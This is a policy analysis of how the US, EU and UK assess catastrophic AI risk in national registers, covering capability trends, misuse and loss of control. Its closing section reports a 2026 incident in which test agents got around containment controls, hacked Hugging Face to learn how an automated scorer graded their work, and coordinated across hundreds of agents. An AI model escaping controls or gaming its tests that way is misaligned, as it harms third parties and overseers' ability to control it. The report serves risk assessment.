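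### The United States: a law about catastrophe

Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, two officials must coordinate an assessment of the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years: the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA asked for outside help, according to the abstract of the resulting report, *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*. The report, by RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

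A separate chapter on AI covers how it could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, or the breakdown of government, the economy and critical infrastructure. It also covers "global human disempowerment", in which people no longer decide their own future. Most of the harms in the first four categories could also occur without AI. Disempowerment is closest to what AI researchers mean by loss of control, although people could also lose power gradually by handing over decisions one at a time.

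This structure covers AI as a whole in a separate chapter and also shows, through links to pandemics and nuclear war, how it could worsen other dangers. European assessors often have to choose between these two approaches. The chapters overlap, since an AI-assisted pandemic belongs under both AI and pandemics, so they are more useful for understanding how catastrophes might happen than for calculating the total risk.

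RAND wrote in an October 2024 summary of the findings that global catastrophic risk had increased overall in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. Asteroids and supervolcanoes did not contribute to the expected increase. The finding combines several hazards, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from AI. Part of the AI chapter covers uncertainty about the size and timing of the risk, which is appropriate because AI could change greatly over 30 years.

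An AI failure that stopped every hospital in one American state would be a national emergency, but the Act's threshold would exclude it from an assessment of threats to civilisation. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessments cover current and near-term dangers, but they serve a different purpose and wouldn't include estimates of how long a hospital's records might be unavailable. A planner who read both could therefore miss the emergency most likely to require backup staff.

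The Act makes clear who is responsible for the assessment, which most foresight studies do not. But coordinating a study is a different task from leading a response. If an AI system escaped from an American developer and spread abroad, FEMA could help people affected in the United States, but its usual work on storms and floods would do little to prepare it to find the system's copies or persuade other governments to shut them down.

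RAND has since continued to study what might prevent an AI catastrophe. In March 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reported on a Delphi survey of 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) looked for the legal and policy measures most likely to reduce the chance of each of three kinds of catastrophe: cyber attacks, the misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control. This is a sensible next step after identifying the danger, since a company's liability for accidents might do little to stop a terrorist. However, the work is still research, and the experts can't assign tasks to federal agencies.

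### The European Union's search for a common method

EU law influences how member states assess risk. Ireland's defence assessment, for instance, follows European Commission guidance and meets EU reporting requirements. But member states still don't share common risk categories, as the Joint Research Centre found when it analysed 47 natural, technological, social and geopolitical risks in 2025.

ERA Portal Austria's *JRC report analyses 47 risks and calls for anticipatory governance* (2025) summarises a Joint Research Centre analysis that drew on 38 reports from EU institutions, scientific publications and consultations. The centre found that definitions, classifications and methods varied widely, and it recommended a comprehensive EU framework that could cover several hazards at once and help countries coordinate across borders. The drivers it identified as most likely to affect many risks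 included technological development, though geopolitical instability was the most common. The portal's short summary doesn't mention AI separately, which is weak evidence about AI's place among the 47 risks.

Governments classify risks differently, so an official in Brussels couldn't find out how often AI contributed to serious incidents by counting entries in their assessments. Suppose an attacker used AI to disable hospitals in the Netherlands and Ireland. Dutch analysts would probably record a cyber threat or a threat to critical infrastructure. One Irish assessment could list the same attack under AI or cybersecurity, and the other could list it as a cyber attack.

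A common form could solve this with two fields, one for what happened and one for what made it more likely or worse. Officials would enter "hospital outage" in the first and "AI" in the second. The form could also record whether other countries used the model involved. Otherwise, each government might assess only the failure of its own hospitals, leaving nobody to assess hospitals failing in ten countries on the same day.

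The Joint Research Centre acknowledged that the different methods now in use together give a richer picture. A single framework could also spread a mistake. If it defined AI risk only as misuse by attackers, every member state would overlook accidents. It would therefore be safer to standardise how countries record AI's contribution and leave them free to write their own scenarios.

The centre wants the EU to plan for Earth system tipping points, thresholds beyond which damage may become irreversible, and this is a useful precedent for AI. Global warming of more than 1.5°C could push the Earth past at least five of the 16 known thresholds. Loss of control of AI might also be irreversible, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Climate scientists can link their thresholds to a temperature, but AI has no equally good measure. The EU's AI Act treats the computing power used to train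 a model as a sign of risk. Clingendael expects this measure to become useless before long as AI improves, so a European framework would also need direct tests of what models can do.

### Why the assessments differ

Legal duties explain part of the difference. The American researchers had to consider civilisation as a whole because the Act told officials to assess global catastrophe. Irish defence officials must meet EU requirements for disaster planning in their assessment, which leads them towards emergencies that ambulances and fire crews can respond to. The Irish prime minister's list is meant for public debate, so its compilers can include a subject as broad as AI without first describing it as a specific event.

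The organisation leading an assessment also influences which risks it considers first. Intelligence services look for hostile people, and the Dutch ones expected deliberate misuse to determine AI's effect on national security in the coming years. An emergency planning office asks which services might stop. Neither has an obvious reason to start with AI systems that cause unintended harm. The two perspectives complement each other only if someone combines them. The Dutch network is well placed to do this because its members include intelligence officers, public health specialists and technical researchers.

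The time span can change the result even when experts agree about the danger. An AI accident with the same steady 0.2% yearly chance as in the British example has about a 1.0% chance of happening over five years. Over 30 years, the chance is:

1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 5.8%

On the British scale, the accident would move from the top of band 2 into band 4 without becoming any more dangerous. If AI progress made the accident more likely each year, the difference would be larger. An American 30-year assessment that treats AI as a leading danger and a European register that doesn't could therefore both be reasonable. Comparing how worried two governments are requires converting their estimates to the same period.

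Secrecy makes all these comparisons less certain. The Dutch intelligence services wrote their AI analysis for a broad public, and they may well have a classified version of some of its judgements, with scores or more detailed scenarios. Irish departments regularly report emerging risks to the task force, and these could include AI accidents that don't appear in a published assessment. American agencies may also keep some scenarios secret.

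A missing public entry therefore doesn't prove that officials have neglected the risk, but hospitals, companies and local authorities have to prepare without one. Members of parliament can sometimes reduce the uncertainty without asking for secret details. A question to a British minister established that his government had loss-of-control scenarios in an unpublished register. Dutch and Irish members could ask whether their governments have written such a scenario, when officials last reviewed it, and which minister would take charge if it happened.

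## Fast-moving AI capabilities and slow revision cycles

An AI scenario that officials last reviewed a year ago may describe systems much weaker than today's. The British government published its last three risk registers on 3 August 2023, 16 January 2025 and 14 July 2026, about 18 months apart. At that pace, the next one will appear around January 2028. If a trend that a government institute measured in February 2026 continues, the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone will be about fourteen times as long by then.

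### How old the evidence is

Editions of the register used to be further apart. According to Rowe's *UK risk register digest*, the government released the 2023 edition three years after the previous one. The evidence in a register also predates its publication. The Cabinet Office based the 2023 register on a classified assessment completed in 2022, so by January 2025 readers were using judgements at least two years old.

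The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* was the first edition to follow a "dynamic" process, in which departments reassess risks more regularly. The Cabinet Office now updates the classified assessment on a rolling basis. A minister may therefore see a newer judgement than a hospital manager, who has to wait for the next public edition.

The Chronic Risks Analysis, which contains the main entry on AI, changes more slowly. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science published it in July 2025 as a "snapshot in time", and ministers plan a new one before the end of this Parliament, which can last until the summer of 2029. A department that reassesses the risk of a cyber attack in early 2028 will have to take the analysis into account, even though it could be two and a half years old by then.

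### What the AI Security Institute measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a set of cyber tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It uses the results to work out the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) sets that reliability at 80%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

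In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had changed its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows in *t* months by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

Over 18 months, the earlier estimate gives 2^(18/8), or about 5, and the later one gives 2^(18/4.7), or about 14.

This difference could determine whether a risk appears in an assessment. Suppose AI can now complete one-hour tasks, and a particular attack would take an expert 20 hours. AI would need about 4.3 more doublings to manage the attack, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. Assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks, so they would expect AI to manage the attack in that time only if they used the faster February estimate.

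The measure has important limits. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Leaving out any single model would put the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the growth over 18 months between 12-fold and 21-fold. AISI also caps how much text a model can process in each attempt, which makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do.

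Two newer models have since exceeded both trends. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test can no longer measure how much better it is than its predecessors. AISI doesn't know whether these models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also uses simulated company networks, which are closer to real conditions. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so a water company whose staff watch for intruders would be a harder target.

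Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from the results of METR, a research non-profit, that the length of software tasks AI can do doubles every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, puts the doubling time for offensive cyber tasks at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures measure task length, so a fourteenfold increase doesn't mean an attack is fourteen times as likely.

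### A growth rate from 2018

Two UK government documents in a row presented a finding from the 2010s as up to date. The Chronic Risks Analysis, by the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science, states that training compute, the computing power used to train AI models, is "currently" doubling every three to four months. It cites the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), whose expert panel also wrote "currently" but took the figure from a 2018 OpenAI analysis covering a period that began in 2012.

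The panel could have noticed the problem, because it wrote elsewhere in its review that computing use at the frontier doubled every six months. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, had given the same figure for notable AI systems in evidence to the review.

*Trends in AI* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November, gives a newer estimate that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The official figure, at least eightfold a year, is well above that range.

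| What is growing | Doubling time in months | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks, AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 5-fold |
| Length of cyber tasks, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 14-fold |
| Length of cyber tasks, Lyptus Research | 5.7 | 9-fold |
| Length of software tasks, METR | 4.2 | 20-fold |
| Training compute, Chronic Risks Analysis | 3–4 | 23-fold to 64-fold |
| Training compute, Epoch AI | 5.2 | 11-fold |
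| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, Epoch AI | 9 | 4-fold |

The error makes little difference to the entry's conclusions, because no score was calculated from the figure and growth is fast at either rate. It would matter much more in a long projection. Over four years, Epoch AI's rate gives 625 times as much computing power, while the official rate gives between about 4,000 and 65,000 times as much.

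A more serious weakness is that the entry contains no measurements of what AI models can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the institute had been testing models since November 2023. The 2025 entry mentions AISI as an example of how the government is reducing the risk, but cites none of its test results. AISI hadn't yet published its trend analysis, but officials elsewhere in government could have asked for the figures.

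Officials also can't correct an old figure by assuming that everything has since sped up. AISI's eight-month estimate proved too slow within three months, but the official figure for growth in training compute was too high. Epoch AI found that growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Updates between editions

The simplest remedy is to publish a short update on the few entries that AI affects most. Specialist bodies already do this in other fields. UKHSA, the British health security agency, has published an assessment of health risks over five years to complement the national register. In June 2026 the US National Academies issued a "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cyber security (Galvin 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). The Dutch analysts updated their 2022 assessment with a trend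 analysis in 2024.

American intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year, which at least keeps its coverage of AI current. They released the latest edition in March, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, notes that it covers the coming year and identifies AI as a critical emerging technology.

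Ministers' annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience is a suitable place for a yearly AI update in Britain. The Cabinet Office also published a progress report on its resilience plan in July 2026, which has a paragraph on AI's effects on jobs, social trust and the spread of fake news but includes no measured trend. Adding AISI's latest results would take only a few lines and would let readers compare them with the following year's figures.

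### Test results that trigger a reassessment

A yearly update could still come ten months after an important change. A government could instead decide in advance which test results would require a new assessment, who must carry it out and how long they have.

British officials already use thresholds when they respond to emergencies. In its 2025 update on the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK Government said that its plan for each catastrophic risk indicates when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. A substantial change in a risk's assessment also makes that risk a priority for national exercises. But the update doesn't mention any result that would oblige a department to reassess a risk. Ireland's early-warning system comes closer to such a trigger, but it still depends on someone deciding that a warning is worth reporting.

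A British rule might give the departments responsible for cyber-attack risks three months to confirm or change their scores whenever a model first completes one of AISI's simulated networks. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" would have triggered a review by May 2026. A rule that applied at every doubling of task length would require a review every 4.7 months, and departments would probably start to treat the reviews as a formality.

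Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but more and more models pass any fixed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations came out in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A rule tied to new releases could miss updates to existing models. AISI's record result came from a later version of a model it had already tested.

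Three months would be a reasonable deadline. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. When a company's restricted model passes a test, the government may therefore have about half a year before attackers can download a similar model, and attackers could have had that model for a year by the time the next register is published.

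### A regular supply of evidence

Someone has to tell the departments about the test results. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI works with the national security community and government experts. AISI says it tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. In the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan says the aim is to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". These statements show that the expertise exists, but don't describe a regular route from AISI's tests to the scores in the register.

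In a simple version of such a route, AISI would send the Cabinet Office a page every three months on what had changed, how certain its staff were and which entries might be affected. The department responsible for each of those entries would record a new score or a reason for keeping the old one. The Cabinet Office has been developing a digital version of the classified assessment in which departments can update their risks and analysts can examine how those risks are connected. Officials could use it to attach a single AISI finding to the entries for attacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems.

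AISI shouldn't set the scores itself. Its staff know what a model can do in a test, but the intelligence agencies know more about who wants to attack, and the department responsible for water knows how long a city can manage without it. AISI also needs access to a model to test it thoroughly. If a developer refuses or delays access, AISI should tell departments, so that they don't mistake the lack of a warning for evidence that the model is safe.

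Smaller governments could share the work of testing AI. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on testing methods and exchange research findings. Each country would still have to judge its own defences, but it wouldn't have to repeat every test.

### Forecasts with stated probabilities

Test results describe models that already exist, and AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction. The likelihood scores in a register concern future events, so every score already contains a forecast about AI, even if nobody has written it down. If officials stated that forecast separately, they could update it without repeating the whole assessment.

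Suppose the chance of a successful attack on a water company over two years is 8% if freely available AI can carry it out unaided, and 2% if it can't. Specialists estimate at *c* the chance that AI will have this ability in time. With these invented numbers, the overall chance in per cent is:

8*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 + 6*c*

A *c* of 0.3 gives a result of 3.8%, which scores 3 for likelihood, and a *c* of 0.7 gives 6.2%, which scores 4. The score changes when *c* passes 0.5, so officials could ask the specialists to estimate *c* every few months and reopen the entry only when the estimate passed 0.5. They could also check later whether the forecast had been right.

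The British government's AI scenarios don't include likelihoods, so they can't provide *c*. AISI's specialists could estimate it, although experts have a mixed record of forecasting AI.

### Stability for planners

Emergency planners have good reason to resist constant revision. In the National Capabilities Assessment, the government checks 23 response capabilities against planning assumptions based on the reasonable worst cases. Officials have been assessing local preparedness in stages since September 2024, and this work has already lasted longer than the interval between two registers. If the scenarios changed every few months, officials couldn't tell whether an area had become better prepared or had faced an easier test. Training and stockpiling also take time, and a register that changed with every new AI model would soon lose its readers' trust.

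This is a strong argument for keeping the scenarios stable, but a weaker one for keeping the likelihoods fixed. A rise from 4% to 6% in the chance of a cyber attack might change how much a minister spends on prevention, but it would hardly change how a hospital prepares. The government could therefore update the likelihoods whenever important evidence arrives and revise the scenarios only in new editions.

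AI will sometimes change the emergency itself, for example by letting attackers disable fifty hospitals at once. Planners would need to know that before the next edition of the risk register. A short warning could identify the assumption that no longer held and leave the rest of the scenario in place.

The government could make such changes soon. It is reviewing the method behind the classified assessment, including the use of several scenarios for one risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027. It has also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that considers how well the country could respond to a wider range of scenarios, much as Kristen MacAskill suggested to the Lords committee. That approach would depend less on knowing the pace of AI progress.

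## Large-scale misuse as an aggravating factor in existing entries

Most of the risk likelihoods that a new AI test result could change are for attacks by people, and government departments are already responsible for those risks. Governments therefore tend to treat large-scale misuse of AI as worsening existing risks. Britain's register covers it under entries such as those for cyber attacks, interference in democracy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers from the non-profits FAS and FLI, similarly presents AI as worsening cyber, information and weapons risks.

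Britain's rule on chronic risks requires the owners of these entries to provide evidence of AI's effect, but not necessarily a new score. Fraud may have no score to raise, because the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science list it as a chronic risk.

### Adjusting a score

The UK government's guide to the register has no formula for turning such evidence into a score. AI could change any of the three factors in an attack's likelihood: intent, capability and vulnerability. An owner could estimate the change in capability by breaking the attack into stages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks six AI risks, including weapons and cyber attacks, into steps from the initial hazard to the harm.

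The table does the same for an unspecified attack that one group attempts once in two years. All the numbers are invented. Each percentage is the group's chance of completing a stage if it has completed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Without AI | AI improves planning | AI improves production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Obtaining materials | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Production | 10% | 10% | 30% |
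| Carrying out the attack | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Perfect planning hardly improves this group's chance of success, because planning wasn't its obstacle, so the likelihood score stays at 2. Help with production triples the chance of success and raises the score to 3. An owner therefore needs evidence of whether AI helps with the hardest stages, which a demonstration that AI can write a good plan doesn't provide.

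AI might also allow more groups to try. If three groups act independently, each with a 1.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.012)³, or about 3.6%. Laboratory tests can't measure how many groups there are, so the intelligence agencies have to estimate that number. Defenders use AI too, so the owner has to estimate the net effect.

The owner also has to know what the old score was based on. If it was based on recent attacks, and some of those attackers already used AI, raising it to account for AI would count AI's contribution to those attacks twice.

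Even a correct adjustment may not change the published score. The new entries for cyber attacks on water, data and police systems already have a likelihood score of 4, which covers 5 to 25%. If AI made one of these attacks four times as likely, raising its likelihood from 6% to 24%, the score would still be 4.

Official judgements about AI misuse are often too vague for this kind of calculation. The UK government's 2023 *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged it highly likely that criminals' use of generative AI would make scams, ransomware and impersonation more frequent and sophisticated, but less likely that criminals would use it to create new kinds of malware before 2025. It also expected terrorists to remain dependent on physical supplies for sophisticated physical attacks. Assessing threats separately and distinguishing knowledge from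 materials is sensible, but "highly likely" only expresses confidence that a threat would grow. To change a score, a risk's owner also needs an estimate of how much the threat would grow.

### Simulated network attacks

The most detailed public evidence on capability is about cyber attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the 32-step simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. When staff told the first version of Mythos Preview to attack, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

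With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The later version's 6 in 10 may reflect a real improvement, luck or both. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic had also given this later version to its partners, so an owner who relied on the first result would have been assessing a model that some organisations had already replaced.

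An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But this assumes that failure has no consequences, as in the undefended simulation, where the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a well-run company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and make the second one much harder.

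The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't yet say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The effect on the water entry's score therefore depends on how many water companies are as poorly defended as the simulated network. AISI doesn't have that figure, but the water department could get it from inspections.

Failed tests need to be interpreted with the same care. In the first evaluation, Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a test that targets industrial control systems. Because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, AISI didn't treat the result as evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A risk owner who had recorded the failure as reassuring would have had to withdraw that judgement once the later version succeeded.

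AISI plans tests with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. Those results would be much more useful for a register, because the reasonable worst case for a water company is an attack on a working business with staff on duty.

### A biology trial and a persuasion study

For biological attacks, the best-designed public study is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It tested whether help from AI improved the work of 153 novices in a biology laboratory. On the main measure, those with AI did not differ significantly from those without.

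A randomised trial is stronger evidence than a quiz, because people can know the right answer and still fail in the lab. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was simply more talented. The result is a good reason not to raise the score for biological attacks just because AI models answer biology questions well.

The result doesn't prove that AI makes no difference, because a trial of this size can miss a doubling of the success rate when success is rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of the participants had AI, and that 5% of people succeed without it and 10% with it. The researchers would expect about 4 successes in one group and 8 in the other, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Yet a doubling could be enough to change an entry's score. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and a study of novices can't settle how much AI would help someone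 with laboratory training, who may be the more worrying attacker.

More studies of this kind will be slow to appear. ASIS's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes a warning by Bengio and colleagues that researchers who study how AI can help with weapons, or publish their results, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Much of the data on states' use of AI is also classified. British assessors may therefore have better evidence than anyone outside government, but a hospital that reads the public register cannot check how they used it. Based on the public evidence alone, an owner could reasonably leave the central estimate for a biological attack unchanged and widen the range around it.

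The evidence of increased capability is clearer for persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds but wouldn't act on it.

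But donating is different from voting, and a propagandist has to reach people before persuading them. If a campaign reaches 5% of voters and changes the votes of 4% of those, it changes 0.2% of all votes. Doubling either its reach or its persuasiveness would double that share. The study provides evidence about persuasiveness, but the owner of the election entry would have to get the figure for reach from social media companies or investigators. Rival campaigns can also use AI, and voters may become more suspicious once they know campaigns are using it.

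According to Infosecurity Magazine, the entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. The persuasion study is relevant mainly to the information space, while AISI's network tests are relevant to election infrastructure and hacked material. Because these are very different kinds of evidence, the entry's owner would do better to record each separately than to make a single adjustment for AI.

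Politics can affect whether an owner looks for such evidence. Defense One (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing in March about a data-extortion operation that had used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services. Neither the hearing nor the new American threat assessment dealt meaningfully with AI in election interference, a subject widely discussed in 2024. A country that treats AI only as an aggravating factor can overlook one kind of misuse in this way, even if no one has decided that the danger has passed.

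### Three risks with one cause

So far, each owner has adjusted one entry. The method's main weakness is that separate scores can't show how likely several attacks are to happen together when the same development makes them all easier.

Take three attacks, each with a 3% chance of happening in the next two years. The figures are invented. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least two is:

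3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

Now suppose that all three depend on one enabling condition, such as the release of a very capable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The condition has a 10% chance of arising. If it does, each attack has a 30% chance, and otherwise none of them can happen. Each entry still reads 3%, because 10% of 30% is 3%. But the chance of at least two attacks becomes:

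0.1 × (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³) ≈ 2.2%

| Outcome over two years | Independent attacks | One enabling condition |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack | 3% | 3% |
| At least one | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| At least two | 0.26% | 2.2% |
| All three | 0.003% | 0.27% |

The average number of attacks is the same in both columns. With a shared cause, the country is more likely to have no attacks in the two years, but about eight times as likely to have two or more and a hundred times as likely to have all three. An official who looks only at the three entries can't tell which column applies.

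The example is extreme, since real attackers can carry out attacks without AI. If each attack had a 1.5% chance without the condition and 16.5% with it, the probability in each entry would still be 3%, and the chance of two or more attacks would be about 0.8%. That is three times the figure for independent attacks, so even a partly shared cause matters. But a hostile group with few people may have to choose a single target, which makes attacks less likely to coincide. "At least two" also means two within the same two years, so the attacks might be months apart, which would strain budgets and stockpiles more than ambulance crews.

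The same difficulty arises with expert estimates. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely AI risks were to cause more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance at 10% or higher over five years if current trends continue. For weapons and cyber attacks, it stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures. If the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. The total is therefore hard to estimate without knowing how far the risks share causes.

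In any case, a department couldn't copy these estimates into a national register, because they cover harm worldwide and the threshold counts a very expensive computer failure the same as an attack that kills a million people.

### Linked and compound scenarios today

British officials do consider combinations of risks, mostly by describing them in words. In a linked risk, one emergency causes another, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. In a compound risk, several emergencies coincide and make each other worse. The register's entry on a national power outage covers the effects on water, communications and transport, and the 2026 edition draws on the 2025 blackout across Spain and Portugal.

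The register also has eight "linked scenarios", which may be variants of the same emergency rather than combinations of different ones. The UK government's guide doesn't define the term, but in its matrix some entries share a number and differ by a letter, such as the three kinds of flooding. There are eight more of these lettered entries than there are numbers for them, which matches the count of linked scenarios. If these are the linked scenarios, none of them combines two different attacks.

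The Chronic Risks Analysis, by the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science, goes further by using a map of connected risks to write harder scenarios for policymakers to test their plans against. Arrows on the map show where one risk makes another worse or milder, which suits AI because it could help design vaccines as well as weapons. Threats from hostile states have the most connections and directly affect 11 acute risks. The arrows have no numbers, so an official can see that two attacks are connected but not whether they are eight times as likely to coincide or only slightly more likely.

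In March 2026 an MP asked whether Britain was protected against extreme weather, a cyber attack and a supply chain failure happening at the same time. Dan Jarvis relied in his reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, on "flexible, generic capabilities" that deal with the common consequences of several emergencies. This is a good approach as long as somebody adds up the demands on those capabilities. Suppose the country has 60 specialists who can restore industrial computer systems, and the plans for water, energy and hospitals are each based on having 40 of them. There are enough for any one plan, but attacks on two of these sectors in the same week would need 80.

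The government will have a chance to do this sum in practice during Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, planned for 2027. Defence Online (2026) reports that it will be the largest British home defence exercise in decades, with ministers and hundreds of officials spending several days responding to hybrid attacks. In such an exercise, the common cause of the attacks is an enemy government. The organisers could add a version in which several unconnected groups use the same AI model for their attacks. Officials couldn't then end the attacks by deterring or negotiating with one state.

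### Adjusted entries or a joint scenario

The strongest reason to keep misuse inside existing entries is that somebody is already responsible for them. The health service has to treat the victims of a biological attack whether or not AI helped the attacker. The Cabinet Office says that since COVID-19, planners have extended the pandemic scenario from influenza to all five routes of transmission, and the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. The government also plans a new preparedness strategy with about £1 billion for health protection. A new "AI misuse" entry would start without these preparations, and its owner would have to rely on other departments for them.

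Departments that own separate entries are less well placed to prevent a shared cause. Suppose each of the three attacks would cost £1 billion, and a control on the release of dangerous models would cut the chance of the enabling condition from 10% to 5%. The chance of each attack would fall from 3% to 1.5%, saving each department £15 million on average. If the control costs £30 million, no department would pay for it alone, but the country should buy it because the three departments would save £45 million together. Somebody has to consider the three entries together to make this calculation.

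Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that rules for individual sectors are necessary but not sufficient. They also wanted central coordination, because general-purpose AI can cause harm in so many fields.

The register's 95 risks make 4,465 possible pairs, and no government could write and score a joint scenario for each one. Officials could instead start from a few plausible causes, such as a widely available model that is good at both cyber attacks and biology, and ask which entries each would affect. A joint scenario could also lead to double counting if it appeared on the matrix beside the attacks it contains.

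Departments could keep their existing entries and scores and record their assumptions about AI separately. The Cabinet Office could then combine those assumptions into one scenario and use it to test whether the departments' plans depend on the same people and equipment. Its COBR Directorate would be well placed to do this, since it was formed in 2025 to bring long-term resilience and crisis response together. The directorate would need the departments' actual estimates, because a likelihood score of 3 covers anything between 1% and 5%.

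## Loss of control as a possible entry of its own

If criminals use an AI model to attack a water company, a British department already has a risk register entry and a plan for it. No public entry covers an AI system that does the same damage without being told to. The science department's loss-of-control scenarios are in an unpublished register, so a hospital or water company can't use them to plan. A public entry would be worth having if officials could describe the emergency precisely and the description led somebody to prepare differently.

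### Neither an accident nor an attack

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "loss of control" for several different things. People might gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back, somebody might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, or a system might undermine its operators' control without anyone intending it to. British assessors could treat gradual handover as a chronic risk and deliberate release as a malicious threat, but the unintended case has no obvious place among their risk categories.

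Loss of control resembles an accident because nobody meant any harm, but an AI agent that is blocked, unlike water behind a closed valve, may look for another way to finish its task. It also resembles an attack, except that there is no hostile group to arrest, deter or negotiate with. The worst form of loss of control has never happened, so assessors have no record on which to base a score.

Ownership of the risk is also unclear, because several public bodies each have part of the necessary knowledge, and the company that can switch the system off may be in another country.

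### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff were measuring the cyber skills of models with reduced safeguards, using controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got around those controls and searched outside systems for ways to pass their tests. Some of the 898 test tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

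Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. An assessor looking for intent would find deliberate planning but no wish to harm Hugging Face.

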